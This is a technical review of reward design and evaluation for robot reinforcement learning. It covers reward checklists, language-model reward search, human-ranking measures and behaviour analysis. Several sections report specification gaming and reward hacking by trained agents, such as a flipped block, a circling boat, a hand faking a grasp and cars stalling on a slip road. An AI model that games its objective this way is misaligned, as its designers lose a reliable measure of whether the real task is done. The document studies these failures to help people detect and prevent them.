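Booth and colleagues tested only Hungry Thirsty, a simple task with few states, six actions and no reward terms for location. They note that it has an agreed performance metric, which many real tasks lack. The percentages therefore can't be applied to robot arms or drones.

Designers of robot rewards probably also make the mistake of judging a reward by single states instead of its sum over an episode. A robot's reward often has ten or more terms, which makes that sum harder to foresee than with four numbers. One arm learned to crash immediately to escape its acceleration penalty, and one legged robot stood still until the last moment, although both rewards looked reasonable for any single step.

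The evidence on overfitting is mixed. In Hao's experiments, the proximity and height penalties increased clearance with PPO, SAC and TD3, but the full reward had the higher safe success rate at the training radius with only some of them. Robot designers also have less freedom to train on the task metric alone, because a robot may need millions of random steps to earn its first reward.

Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward, one that defines the task and one that the designer may tune freely as a setting of the learning algorithm. Researchers can then use the first version to compare algorithms fairly. If they instead tune a reward for one algorithm and use it to test another, the second algorithm starts at a disadvantage.

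### Eight checks on a reward function

Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks for faults in a reward and applied them to 19 publications on autonomous driving, ten of which they studied closely. Failing any of the first four checks reveals a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome, without a guarantee that the best policy stays the same | Clearly present in 13 of 19 |
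| Preference order | Two trips that people and the reward rank differently | 7 of 9 preferred a crash halfway to a parked car |
| Accepted risk | The crash rate at which driving and parking earn the same | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager causes |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that increases the return | No blatant cases |
| Missing terms | Outcomes that matter but have no term, such as passenger comfort | No count |
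| Redundant terms | Outcomes that several terms penalise, such as a collision penalty and a repair cost | No count |
| Trial and error | Changes to the reward that only serve to improve the agent's results | All 8 with a known process |
| Incomplete description | No mention of the discount factor, time step or termination rule | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues suspect that the published rewards have few blatant loopholes because trial and error removes them. A designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward. A subtler fault, such as rewarding the car slightly too much for staying near the middle of the lane, is easier to miss.

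One of the published reward functions fails the shaping check because it rewards the car for keeping its distance from other vehicles. Knox and colleagues class this as shaping, since distance is a means of avoiding crashes and not an outcome in itself. They warn that a similar term, a penalty for changing lanes, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Hao's proximity penalty would also fail the check, even though it protected the arm when the pillars became thicker.

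Whether clearance needs its own reward term depends on why the designer values it. If people feel unsafe when a robot passes close to them, clearance is itself an outcome and needs one. If clearance matters only because the obstacles may turn out larger than expected, the designer could instead train with obstacles of varying size and rely on the collision penalty. The second approach is closer to the advice of Knox and colleagues, but the designer has to know how the obstacles will vary.

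A reward term can measure an outcome badly even when everyone agrees that the outcome matters. Suppose a taxi receives reward in proportion to the share of the route it completes. A taxi that always stops halfway then receives the same average reward as one that completes half of its trips and never starts the others, but Knox and colleagues would prefer the second for their own commutes.

### How many safe trips offset one crash?

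The check on accepted risk takes only a few lines of arithmetic. One of the published rewards is for a car that has to turn left at an intersection. The car receives 1 for completing the turn, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful turn takes 4 seconds, that a crash happens after 2 seconds and that a waiting car runs into the time limit at 20 seconds. Without discounting, the returns are:

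- completed turn: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- waiting: −100 × 0.01 = −1

Compared with waiting, a completed turn gains 1.8 and a crash loses 9.1. The number of completed turns that offset one crash is therefore

9.1 / 1.8 ≈ 5.1

Under this reward, a car that crashes once for every six completed turns scores higher than a car that waits. The turn is about 20 m long, so the break-even rate is one collision every 110 m. Estimates by Knox and colleagues imply roughly 2,000 km per collision for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17, and about 75,000 km for drivers of that age in general. For the break-even rate to match that of drivers of that age in general, the collision penalty would have to be almost 7 million instead of 10.

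Comparing crashes per kilometre makes this reward look somewhat worse than it is, because a left turn is more dangerous than an average stretch of road. But even without that comparison, nobody would accept a driver who crashes on one in every six or seven left turns.

The calculation also depends heavily on the time limit. If a designer raised it from 20 to 200 seconds to let the car wait longer for a gap in traffic, waiting until the end would incur a penalty of 10 instead of 1. A crash would then score only 0.1 less than waiting, while a completed turn would score 10.8 more. Attempting the turn would therefore earn more reward on average than waiting, even if the car crashed a hundred times for every turn it completed.

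Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every reward term in money, so that the terms need no separate weights. Some prices already exist, such as the $11.6 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death in 2020. Prices for passenger discomfort or frightening a pedestrian would be harder to find, but a designer who chooses weights for these terms is already pricing them implicitly.

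### When a robot exploits a reward term

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching the block. Instead of stacking the red block, the arm learned to flip it upside down, which put the bottom face on top. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Specification gaming* to illustrate behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended result.

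The reward failed because stacking the red block and flipping it can raise its bottom face to the same height. If both blocks are equally tall, the face ends up one block height above the table either way. Both outcomes then earn the same reward per step, but flipping is easier and faster. Multiplying the height term by ten would increase both rewards equally, so the designer has to change what the term measures, for instance by also requiring the red block to be upright and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

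This differs from an unintended trade-off, such as the arm that drives through a pillar because the contact penalty is only 0.2 per step. That term measures the right thing, and a higher weight corrects the problem. The check for loopholes by Knox and colleagues applies to both cases. The designer changes the bad trajectory just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then compares the two returns. If the bad trajectory earns more, the reward encourages the behaviour. If it earns less, the fault probably lies in training. The designer can then ask whether a different weight would put the two trajectories in the right order. It would for the arm and the pillar, but for the block the height term needs a new definition.

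Some failures can be attributed to either a badly weighted reward term or a badly chosen one. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Lowering the weight of the blocks far enough might have made finishing the race the better choice. However, the designers did not value hitting blocks in itself, and a potential-based term would have guided the boat without rewarding it for circling.

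Some policies exploit flaws in the simulator rather than in the reward formula. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Policies can also exploit a reward learned from human judgements. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

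Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective line between such behaviour and a welcome surprise. A gait no engineer would have thought of may be a clever solution or may exploit a quirk of the simulated floor, and engineers can't tell which from the reward formula. They also expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, because a weak algorithm may never find the loophole. A reward that worked for years with one algorithm could therefore fail with a better one.

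### Rewards written by language models

A language model can take over the trial and error. The best-known early system is Eureka, from 2023, which used GPT-4. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) and *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describe its loop:

1. The language model reads the simulator's source code and writes a batch of reward functions as computer programs.
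2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy with each reward.
3. A fitness function, which is a task metric in the form of code, scores the policies.
4. The language model receives a summary of the scores and the training statistics, and writes an improved batch.

Eureka's rewards did better than human-designed ones on 24 of 29 simulated tasks, and a simulated hand trained on them learned to spin a pen. The method takes a lot of computation because each candidate reward needs its own training run. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes an alternative that takes less, in which a language model rewrites the robot's control program after each attempt, without reinforcement learning. According to the paper, this method will perform worse on tasks that benefit from large-scale training.

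Later systems mostly change how the search works. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the search as a tree and compares this method with Eureka, run at its default of 16 candidates per round. *MLREF* (2026) reuses modules of reward code. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses a version of Eureka's loop as a baseline, with GPT-6 Astra in place of GPT-4. This version runs only two rounds of two candidates each, and the language model compares the candidates itself instead of following a fixed selection rule.

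All of these searches need some standard of success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* argues that Eureka can't work out what good performance is, because it relies on an existing fitness function. If that function omits something, the search does not select for it. For example, if a search chose among Hao's five rewards by the safe success rate at the training radius, it would pick the version with only the distance term, the collision penalty and the step cost. That version scored one point more than the full reward, but it kept about a fifth of the clearance and usually failed with the thickest pillars. More candidates and a better language model would not help, because the score doesn't measure clearance.

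In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, the agent also builds the task environment and the evaluator. This removes the need for an existing fitness function, but it may remove an independent check. A language model that omits clearance from the reward could easily omit it from the evaluator too.

When designers pick the highest-scoring of many candidate rewards, its score is also likely to be inflated by luck. If 16 rewards are equally good, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 16 single runs will on average be about 18 points above the true mean, compared with about 6 points for two candidates. Retraining with the chosen reward on new seeds gives an unbiased score, and retraining with a second algorithm would show whether the search has overfitted the reward to the first. People who tune rewards by hand face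 the same problem, but they rarely try as many versions.

Eureka can take human input during its search, and a related system, Text2Reward, lets a person describe what the robot did wrong before the language model revises the reward code. Someone who sees the arm skim past a pillar can ask for more clearance even if no score measures it.

### Checking a reward against human rankings

People often find it easier to say which of two trajectories is better than to score either one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, used this to build the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how closely a person's ranking of trajectories, or of distributions of trajectories, matches the ranking by return under a given reward. It extends the preference-order check of Knox and colleagues from one pair of trajectories to a whole list.

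The three paths past a pillar from the first section show how such a measure works. Path A takes 12 steps, two of them in contact with the pillar. Path B takes 16 steps with no contact, and path C takes 18 steps, one of them in contact. Suppose a person cares most about avoiding contact and ranks the paths B, C, A. Each step carries a penalty of 0.05. Agreement in the table is Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order.

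| Collision penalty per step | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Ranking by the reward | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 | A, B, C | −0.33 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.10 | B, A, C | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 | B, C, A | 1 |

At a penalty of 0.2, the reward already ranks the correct path first, but agreement is imperfect because the reward also ranks a path with two steps of contact above one that has a single step of contact but is six steps longer. That ranking could matter in a room where path B is blocked. Any penalty above 0.3 gives perfect agreement, so the designer can't use these three paths to choose between 0.5 and 50.

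The trajectory alignment coefficient compares a reward with a person's rankings, whereas EPIC and STARC need a true reward for comparison. Like them, it is unaffected by potential-based shaping. Muslimani and colleagues found that 11 practitioners chose between rewards significantly better when they could see the coefficient. However, the study was small, and choosing between finished rewards is easier than writing one.

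In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants took on the harder task of adjusting reward weights for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land. Some of them saw the coefficient for each set of weights they proposed. The paper also introduces Soft-TAC, a version of the coefficient that can train a reward model directly on human preferences. It proves that the best reward under Soft-TAC agrees with the human preferences and stays the same when the preference data contain noise. The proof presumably needs some limit on the noise, since mostly wrong answers would favour the opposite reward.

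The coefficient can only detect faults that affect how the chosen trajectories are ranked. If every path in the list passes the pillars at about the same distance, a reward without a proximity penalty can produce the same ranking as a person who cares a great deal about clearance. A designer who suspects a missing term should therefore include pairs of paths that differ mainly in what that term would measure, such as one that passes a pillar at 1 cm and a slightly longer one that passes at 5 cm. Finding such pairs requires some idea of what might be missing, and watching the trained robot may be the best way to get one.

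## Why can similar scores hide different behaviour?

Two delivery robots can earn the same return even if one of them collides four times as often as the other. Suppose the reward has a progress term, a collision penalty and an effort penalty. A fast robot earns 100 for progress and loses 20 for collisions and 10 for effort. A careful robot earns 80 and loses 5 for each. Their returns are

fast: 100 − 20 − 10 = 70

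careful: 80 − 5 − 5 = 70

The fast robot's extra progress exactly offsets its extra penalties, and nobody can work out the separate terms from the total.

### What an average leaves out

Averaging over episodes loses information in a similar way. One robot might score 70 in every episode, while another scores 100 in nine episodes out of ten and −200 in the tenth, when it falls down a staircase. Both average 70. In 2019 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommended also looking at the worst cases and at the results for each group of users, robots or objects, because a factory needs a policy that works on every robot. One measure they suggest, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst fraction of episodes. Over the worst tenth, the first robot averages 70 and the second averages −200.

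An average over joints and time can hide a failure within a single movement. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid to lift one leg. The training program made the target motion larger whenever the average error over the joints was below 0.25 radians, or about 14°. The error averaged only 0.06 to 0.07 radians, so the target grew at every check. But the hip of the lifting leg was missing its target by 59°, and the robot had not learned to stand on one leg. If one joint out of ten is off by 59° (1.03 radians) for 30% of the motion, it adds very little to the average:

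1.03 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.03 radians

Checking for falls didn't help either, because a robot that keeps both feet on the ground doesn't fall. Bora recommends using the largest error instead of the average, and checking that the lifted foot carries almost no weight.

### What a test can miss

A success rate measures whether the robot succeeded, but not how. For example, the safe success rate of Hao's arm under training conditions barely changed when the arm's clearance grew fivefold. A safety margin matters only when conditions differ from those in training, so a test under training conditions can't show that the margin is missing.

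In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) trained policies for four simulated robots and then changed physical properties such as limb length, joint damping or ground friction. Many of these changes made a fully trained policy fail completely.

Bora also tested the humanoid with pushes stronger than those used in training, which were random and reached up to 0.5 m/s. While walking, the humanoid fell in 3% of cases when pushed at 0.5 m/s and in 47% at 2 m/s. While standing still, it fell in 10% and 62% of cases, respectively.

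An earlier version of this push test gave misleading results. All the simulated robots started together and were pushed after the same delay, so the push hit them all at the same point in their stride. When pushed from one side, 88% fell at 0.5 m/s but only 50% fell at 2 m/s. Adding more robots would not have fixed this, because the push would have hit them at that same point too. Bora fixed it by pushing each robot at a random time. Another summary could also hide falls, because it gave the largest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, even though 38% of the robots fell when pushed in a different direction.

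Scores from training can also reflect the random actions the algorithm adds to explore. In Bora's leg-lifting runs, a measure of foot height reached 61% to 69% of its target during training. Without the random actions, the policy didn't lift the foot at all. The random actions had been tipping the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass. All of Bora's results come from one seed in simulation, but these measurement errors don't depend on the seed.

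### Comparing agents trained with different rewards

Returns from two reward functions are not on the same scale, so a higher return doesn't necessarily mean a better robot. The table shows the fast and careful robots' scores under three rewards. Each robot behaves the same way under all three.

| Reward function | Fast robot | Careful robot |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 70 | 70 |
| No effort penalty | 80 | 75 |
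| Collision penalty doubled | 50 | 65 |

Suppose a designer trains one policy with all three terms and gets the careful robot, then trains another without the effort penalty and gets the fast robot. The training logs show returns of 70 and 80. The 10-point difference arises only because the second return leaves out the effort penalty. When both policies are scored with all three terms, each gets 70.

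Scoring both policies with the same formula solves this problem, but the formula may still omit something important. If two trajectories differ only in a quantity the formula leaves out, they earn exactly the same return, so an agent's training reward can't be used to detect differences in anything that reward omits.

Bora encountered this problem after removing a penalty on rotating the humanoid's waist. On rough terrain, the robot kept its waist twisted to the 45° limit at every step. Its average reward was 27.4, compared with 25.7 for a corrected policy, and it fell in 2.8% of episodes instead of 5.3%. The average rewards are hard to compare because the two reward functions treat the waist differently. The fall rates can be compared directly, but the twisted robot did better on those too, so finding the fault required looking at the waist angle.

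Bora explains that a joint with no reward term drifts towards whichever side gives even a slight advantage elsewhere, until it reaches its limit. A designer might therefore want to plot every joint angle, including those with no reward term.

### Tracking each objective separately

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues proposed in 2019 that researchers count violations of each safety constraint separately and measure the return from each reward term. Their 2020 study did this for four simulated tasks.

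| Task | Safety constraints |
|---|---|
| Swing a pole upright by moving a cart | cart position, cart acceleration, speed of the pole when nearly upright |
| Walk on two legs | joint angles, joint speeds, upright torso, dangerous falls |
| Walk on four legs | joint angles, joint speeds, upright body, force on the feet |
| Walk as a humanoid | joint angles, joint speeds, upright body, force on the head and torso, force on the feet |

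They trained policies with two algorithms, D4PG (an extension of DDPG) and DMPO (a relative of MO-MPO), using five seeds each. They began with the task reward alone, so the policies had no incentive to respect the constraints. Plotting each constraint over an episode showed that the cart broke its position and acceleration limits most often while swinging back and forth, which a total for the episode would not show.

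Dulac-Arnold and colleagues then trained with a mixed reward:

(1 − α) · task reward + α · number of constraints satisfied

They varied α from 0 to 1 and plotted the task reward and the violations of each constraint separately. As α increased, the policies soon began to satisfy the constraints, but too large an α quickly made them worse at the task. A designer could use these curves to look for a value of α that prevents most violations before the task reward falls.

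The mixed reward alone could not show this, because it changes with α even when the behaviour stays the same. But separate counts also lose information, because a slight violation counts the same as a serious one.

### When more capable agents do worse

Krakovna and colleagues expected faults in rewards to cause more problems as algorithms improve. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by training agents on a proxy reward, a flawed measure of what the designer wants, and scoring them on the true reward. The four environments were road traffic, blood glucose control, the response to a COVID outbreak, and the Atari game Riverraid. They altered the reward in nine ways, by changing a weight, replacing one measure with another or measuring only part of the system.

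They then made the agents more capable, mainly by giving their networks 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it fell abruptly at some network size. Only the traffic and glucose tasks have continuous actions, and they account for five of the altered rewards.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell | Abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
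| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | no | no |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | yes | yes |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of the cost of treatment | yes | no |

In the third case, the agent controlled cars that had to join a motorway from a slip road. With small networks, the cars merged and slightly slowed the others, but with larger networks they stopped on the slip road and never merged. Stopping can raise the average speed, which is the proxy reward. In an invented example with 19 cars on the motorway and one joining, all 20 might travel at 28 m/s if the last car merges. If it stays on the slip road, the other 19 can travel at 30 m/s, and the average over all 20 is 28.5 m/s. The proxy reward is higher even though one car never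 completes its journey.

Pan and colleagues also rounded the traffic agent's actions to vary how precisely it could control acceleration. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. Anyone who saw only the proxy reward would have concluded that finer control made no difference.

In most cases, trajectories with a higher proxy reward also tended to have a higher true reward, even for fully trained policies. A designer who checked this correlation would probably have approved the proxies.

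In four of the nine cases, more capable agents did not do worse under the flawed reward. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network isn't always more capable. The choice of true reward in the glucose task is also debatable. The larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced a hospital visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the extra insulin cost more than it saved, but many patients would still prefer the safer treatment.

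### Later tests in continuous control

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reused the traffic and glucose tasks with five seeds. In its glucose task, the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy favours saving money, the reverse of the earlier choice. The table gives the median true reward in thousands. The base policy is a reasonable existing policy, such as a model of human driving.

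| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy reward made traffic about 25 times worse than using the model of human drivers. Policies trained on the true reward did better than the base policies, so the tasks were learnable.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, found the same kind of failure in three standard robot simulations, with ten seeds each. They added a false bonus to each reward to imitate a faulty sensor or a way of tampering with the reward. For example, the arm in Reacher received 50 extra points if it stayed in a small region for 15 steps, and HalfCheetah received a bonus for running fast with its front low. Agents trained with ordinary TD3 learned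 to collect these bonuses even though doing so made them worse at the real task. Because the researchers planted the faults, the experiment can't show how often ordinary robot rewards contain them.

Neither study set out to test whether more capable agents do worse. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) came closer in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* by varying the length of training. They used simulated human preferences between trajectories to correct the proxy rewards for traffic, glucose and the pandemic, then trained new policies on the corrected rewards for longer than usual. The true reward stayed the same or improved for traffic and the pandemic, but eventually fell for glucose. Longer training can therefore expose a fault that remains in a corrected reward, but doesn't always.

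The later tests confirm that a continuous-control policy can do well on a proxy reward and badly on the true one. The evidence that larger networks make this worse still seems to come mainly from the five altered rewards tested in 2022.

### When one number is enough

A company choosing one of ten policies to install needs to rank them, but separate measures may not give a ranking. The fast robot makes more progress, while the careful one has fewer collisions and uses less effort, so someone still has to decide how much each measure matters. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues accept average return as a measure when return is the only thing that matters, and call the total number of safety violations a good overall summary.

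Comparing policies on many measures also makes a false alarm more likely. If two policies are equally good and a researcher compares them on 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one measure will show a difference. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the main score before the test.

Two policies with the same score are equally good if the score includes everything that matters, with the right weights. A designer could check the score by showing people pairs of behaviours that score equally and asking whether they prefer one. If they clearly prefer the careful robot to the fast one, the score has a wrong weight or a missing term. The designer should also ask people to compare whole sets of episodes, such as a set from the steady robot and a set from the robot that sometimes falls downstairs, and use test conditions that match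 the robot's intended use.

The designer also has to repeat these checks on the trained policy's behaviour, because a score that works for ordinary behaviour can fail after training. In Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation of the traffic failure, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes in normal traffic because human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road. Training led the agent into a situation where the two no longer go together.

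They also proved how much a higher proxy reward guarantees. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Each gain is the increase in average reward per step over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The χ² divergence measures how differently the new policy divides its time among situations and actions. If the new policy spends all its time in situations that make up a fifth of the base policy's time, and keeps the base policy's proportions within them, χ² is 4. With a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain above 0.87 standard deviations then guarantees a true improvement. If those situations make up only a thousandth of the base policy's time, χ² is 999 and the same guarantee requires a proxy gain above 13.8 standard deviations.

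To use this formula, a designer must estimate the correlation from true rewards for a sample of ordinary behaviour, perhaps by asking people to rate it. The formula gives no guarantee for a policy that does things the base policy never does, such as parking on the slip road, so the designer must judge that behaviour directly.

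## Which analyses of behaviour reveal the difference?

Simple measurements from recorded test runs reveal many of the differences that don't show up in the score. More elaborate methods help mainly when nobody knows what to measure, or when there are too many policies to inspect one by one. The table lists six common tools.

| Tool | What it needs | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
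| Return split by term | A log of each reward term | Which rewards and penalties differ | Anything the reward omits |
| Distributions of clearance, speed and path length | Recorded positions of the robot and obstacles | Typical margins and rare close passes | Quantities that nobody measured |
| One outcome label per episode | A rule for labelling each episode | How the robot fails | Differences between successful episodes |
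| Tests beyond training | A way to change one condition at a time | Missing safety margins | Weaknesses under other conditions |
| Reward ablation | Retraining with several seeds | What a reward term causes | Effects of the terms left in place |
| Watching recordings | A viewer's time | Movements that nobody expected | Rare events and small differences |

### Measurements from test runs

Splitting the return by term is enough to distinguish the fast and careful delivery robots, which both scored 70. But different behaviour can also produce the same total within a single term. In the running example, an arm loses 1.125 in proximity penalties whether it spends three steps 4 cm from a pillar or one step about 1.1 cm away, although the second behaviour brings it much closer to a collision.

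Recording the smallest clearance in each episode separates these two arms. The whole distribution is more useful than the average alone, because the low end matters most for safety. Estimating the low end takes many episodes. If an arm touches nothing in 50 episodes, the upper limit on its true collision rate is still 5.8% at 95% confidence. After 1,000 episodes without contact, the limit is 0.3%.

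Answering some questions requires looking at two measurements together. For example, plotting speed against clearance at every step would show whether Azad and colleagues' drones slowed down near obstacles.

Success and collision rates are ambiguous if the same episode can count towards both. Suppose an arm reaches its target in 90% of episodes and touches a pillar in 10%. It succeeds without contact in 90% of episodes if all the contacts happen in failed episodes, but in only 80% if they all happen in successful ones. Giving each episode exactly one label removes the ambiguity, as the table does for three of Hao's rewards at the training radius.

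| Reward | Reached the target without contact | Touched a pillar | Missed the target without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 94.3% | 0% | 5.7% |
| No proximity or height penalty | 92.5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Same, with a collision penalty 50 times larger | 90.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% |

The success rates are within about 4 points of each other, but the failures differ. The larger collision penalty removed 5.5 points of collisions and added 7.8 points of missed targets, so the arm mostly exchanged one kind of failure for another. (The last row comes from only ten seeds.)

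Tests outside the training conditions work best when they change one thing at a time, because the designer then knows what caused a failure. Thicker pillars revealed how little clearance Hao's arm left, and a 20 ms delay revealed the weakness of the bounding gait in the study by Kordos and colleagues. Neither test gives information about the other weakness.

The test is more informative if the robot can sense the change and react to it. If the robot can't sense it, as with Hao's pillars, the designer can often predict the result from the clearances already recorded.

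### Removing a reward term or a movement

A reward ablation takes more work than these measurements because the designer has to retrain the robot. But it can show that a reward term causes a behaviour, while measurements of one finished policy show only that the behaviour occurs.

Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, remove movements from the training data instead of terms from the reward. They studied three simulated robots with two objectives each, such as speed and low energy use for HalfCheetah. The policy takes the user's weights on the two objectives as an input. The method has four steps:

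1. Record 25 episodes of up to 500 steps for each of three sets of weights.
2. Cut the recordings into overlapping segments of 20 steps and group similar segments automatically. One group might contain long leaps and another short strides.
3. Train a smaller policy on all the recordings, then train others on the same recordings with one group left out.
4. Compare the returns on each objective.

If leaving out the leaps makes the robot slower but saves energy, the leaps were gaining speed at the cost of energy. Rajapakse and colleagues measure a group's influence on the trade-off with the score

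|w₁·ΔR₁ − w₂·ΔR₂|

Here w₁ and w₂ are the user's weights, and ΔR is the relative fall in each objective's return after the removal. The printed formula uses ΔR₁ twice, presumably by mistake. With equal weights, a 20% fall in one objective and a 20% gain in the other give a score of 0.2. If both objectives fall by 20%, the score is deliberately zero, because a fall in both may only mean that the remaining recordings were poor training data.

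With unequal weights, the score no longer distinguishes these cases. At weights of 0.75 and 0.25, a 20% fall in both objectives scores 0.1, as does a 10% fall in one and a 10% gain in the other. A designer should therefore look at the change in each objective separately.

### Which moments should a person watch?

Watching recordings can reveal a fault that nobody thought to measure, such as the twisted waist of Bora's humanoid. Rare behaviour is easier to miss. If a robot does something dangerous in 2% of episodes, five recorded episodes have only about a 10% chance of including it.

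Long recordings are also tedious, so researchers have looked for ways to pick out the informative moments. An early method is HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, tested on programs that play a version of Pac-Man. It rates the importance of each state s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return after action a, and the maximum and minimum are over all possible actions. A car approaching its motorway exit is in an important state, because missing the exit means a long detour. A choice between two streets that lead to the destination equally fast is unimportant. The algorithm runs the agent 50 times and keeps the five most important moments, each as a clip of 40 steps.

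Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people recruited online watched clips of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose which one should play for them. They earned a bonus for choosing the better agent. A second experiment with 48 people added a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids showing several similar moments. The table compares the odds of a correct choice, which are the number of correct choices divided by the number of wrong ones.

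| Comparison | How many times higher the odds were |
|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against the opening moments of play | 12.1 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random moments, first experiment | 2.4 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random moments, second experiment | 3.1 |
| Varied HIGHLIGHTS against random moments | 5.2 |
| Varied against basic HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents | 4.2 |

If people were right half the time after watching the opening moments, odds 12.1 times higher would mean they were right 92% of the time. The opening moments were especially misleading for the best and worst agents, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart. Amir and Amir suspect this was because the best agent took more risks early in the game. A designer who watches only the first seconds of each recording could misjudge a robot in the same way.

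People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, people judging the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random moments, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary don't know what it left out.

HIGHLIGHTS is harder to apply to robots with continuous actions. Amir and Amir warn that its importance measure may not make sense when there are many possible actions, because an agent would never consider the worst one. A robot arm can apply infinitely many torques, and the worst may be terrible in almost every state. PPO also usually estimates the return from each state, not each action, so it doesn't supply the Q-values that HIGHLIGHTS needs.

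The importance of a moment also depends on the agent's reward. If that reward has no proximity penalty, passing 1 cm from a pillar does not reduce the arm's reward, so the pass may not be among the five clips even if it would alarm a person standing nearby.

HIGHLIGHTS summarises each agent separately, so two summaries may show quite different situations. Amir and Amir suggested that showing the states in which two agents act differently might be a better way to compare them. *I Don't Think So* (2021) took up this idea by summarising the disagreements between policies. Two policies with continuous actions almost always differ slightly, so a version for robots would also need a rule for which disagreements are large enough to show.

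### Grouping policies by what they do

Multi-objective reinforcement learning can produce dozens of policies, which makes it even harder to review behaviour by watching it. In *Navigating Trade-offs*, Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024) used HIGHLIGHTS to group such policies, so that a user can examine the groups first.

One analysis groups policies by both their returns and their behaviour. It represents returns as a vector of averages, with one number per objective, and behaviour as a table of numbers describing the five most important states from 50 runs. It measures the distance between two policies separately in each representation. A search algorithm then looks for groupings that are compact and well separated in both, and offers the user several compromises between the two.

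Osika and colleagues compared their grouping method with a standard one that uses only one of the two descriptions at a time. They scored both methods by hypervolume, which here is higher for a varied set of groupings that do well on both descriptions, up to a maximum of 4. Their method was clearly better for a simulated lunar lander (2.45 against 1.75) and slightly better for motorway driving (1.73 against 1.66). The two methods scored about the same on the other two tasks. These scores don't measure whether the groupings help people choose better policies.

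In the motorway task, the more informative example, a car can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. Its objectives are speed, avoiding collisions and keeping to the right. All 12 trained policies avoided collisions. Grouping the policies by their returns matched grouping them by behaviour about as often as random groupings would.

Three of the policies were fast and had similar returns. When Osika and colleagues watched the clips, they saw two of these policies overtake quickly and flexibly, while the third always stayed well back from the car in front. The returns barely show this difference, though a passenger or another driver might care about it. Both groupings they examined closely also put all three policies in the same group.

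One reason may be that five states give little information about a driving style. The table records where the car and its neighbours were, but not what the car did next.

### From whole trajectories to one vector per policy

*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) replaces the five states with whole trajectories of states and actions. Its method does not need Q-values. It looks for pairs of policies that are close together on the Pareto front but behave very differently.

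In one example, a submarine has to collect a treasure on a grid, and the two objectives are a valuable treasure and a short trip. In the Left-Right version, there are treasures on both sides of the starting point, so policies with nearly the same returns may go in opposite directions. A user who saw only the Pareto front would not know this, and it would matter a great deal if the left side belonged to a hostile country. In the Smooth version, the treasures lie along a curve on one side, and each step along the Pareto front changes the route only a little.

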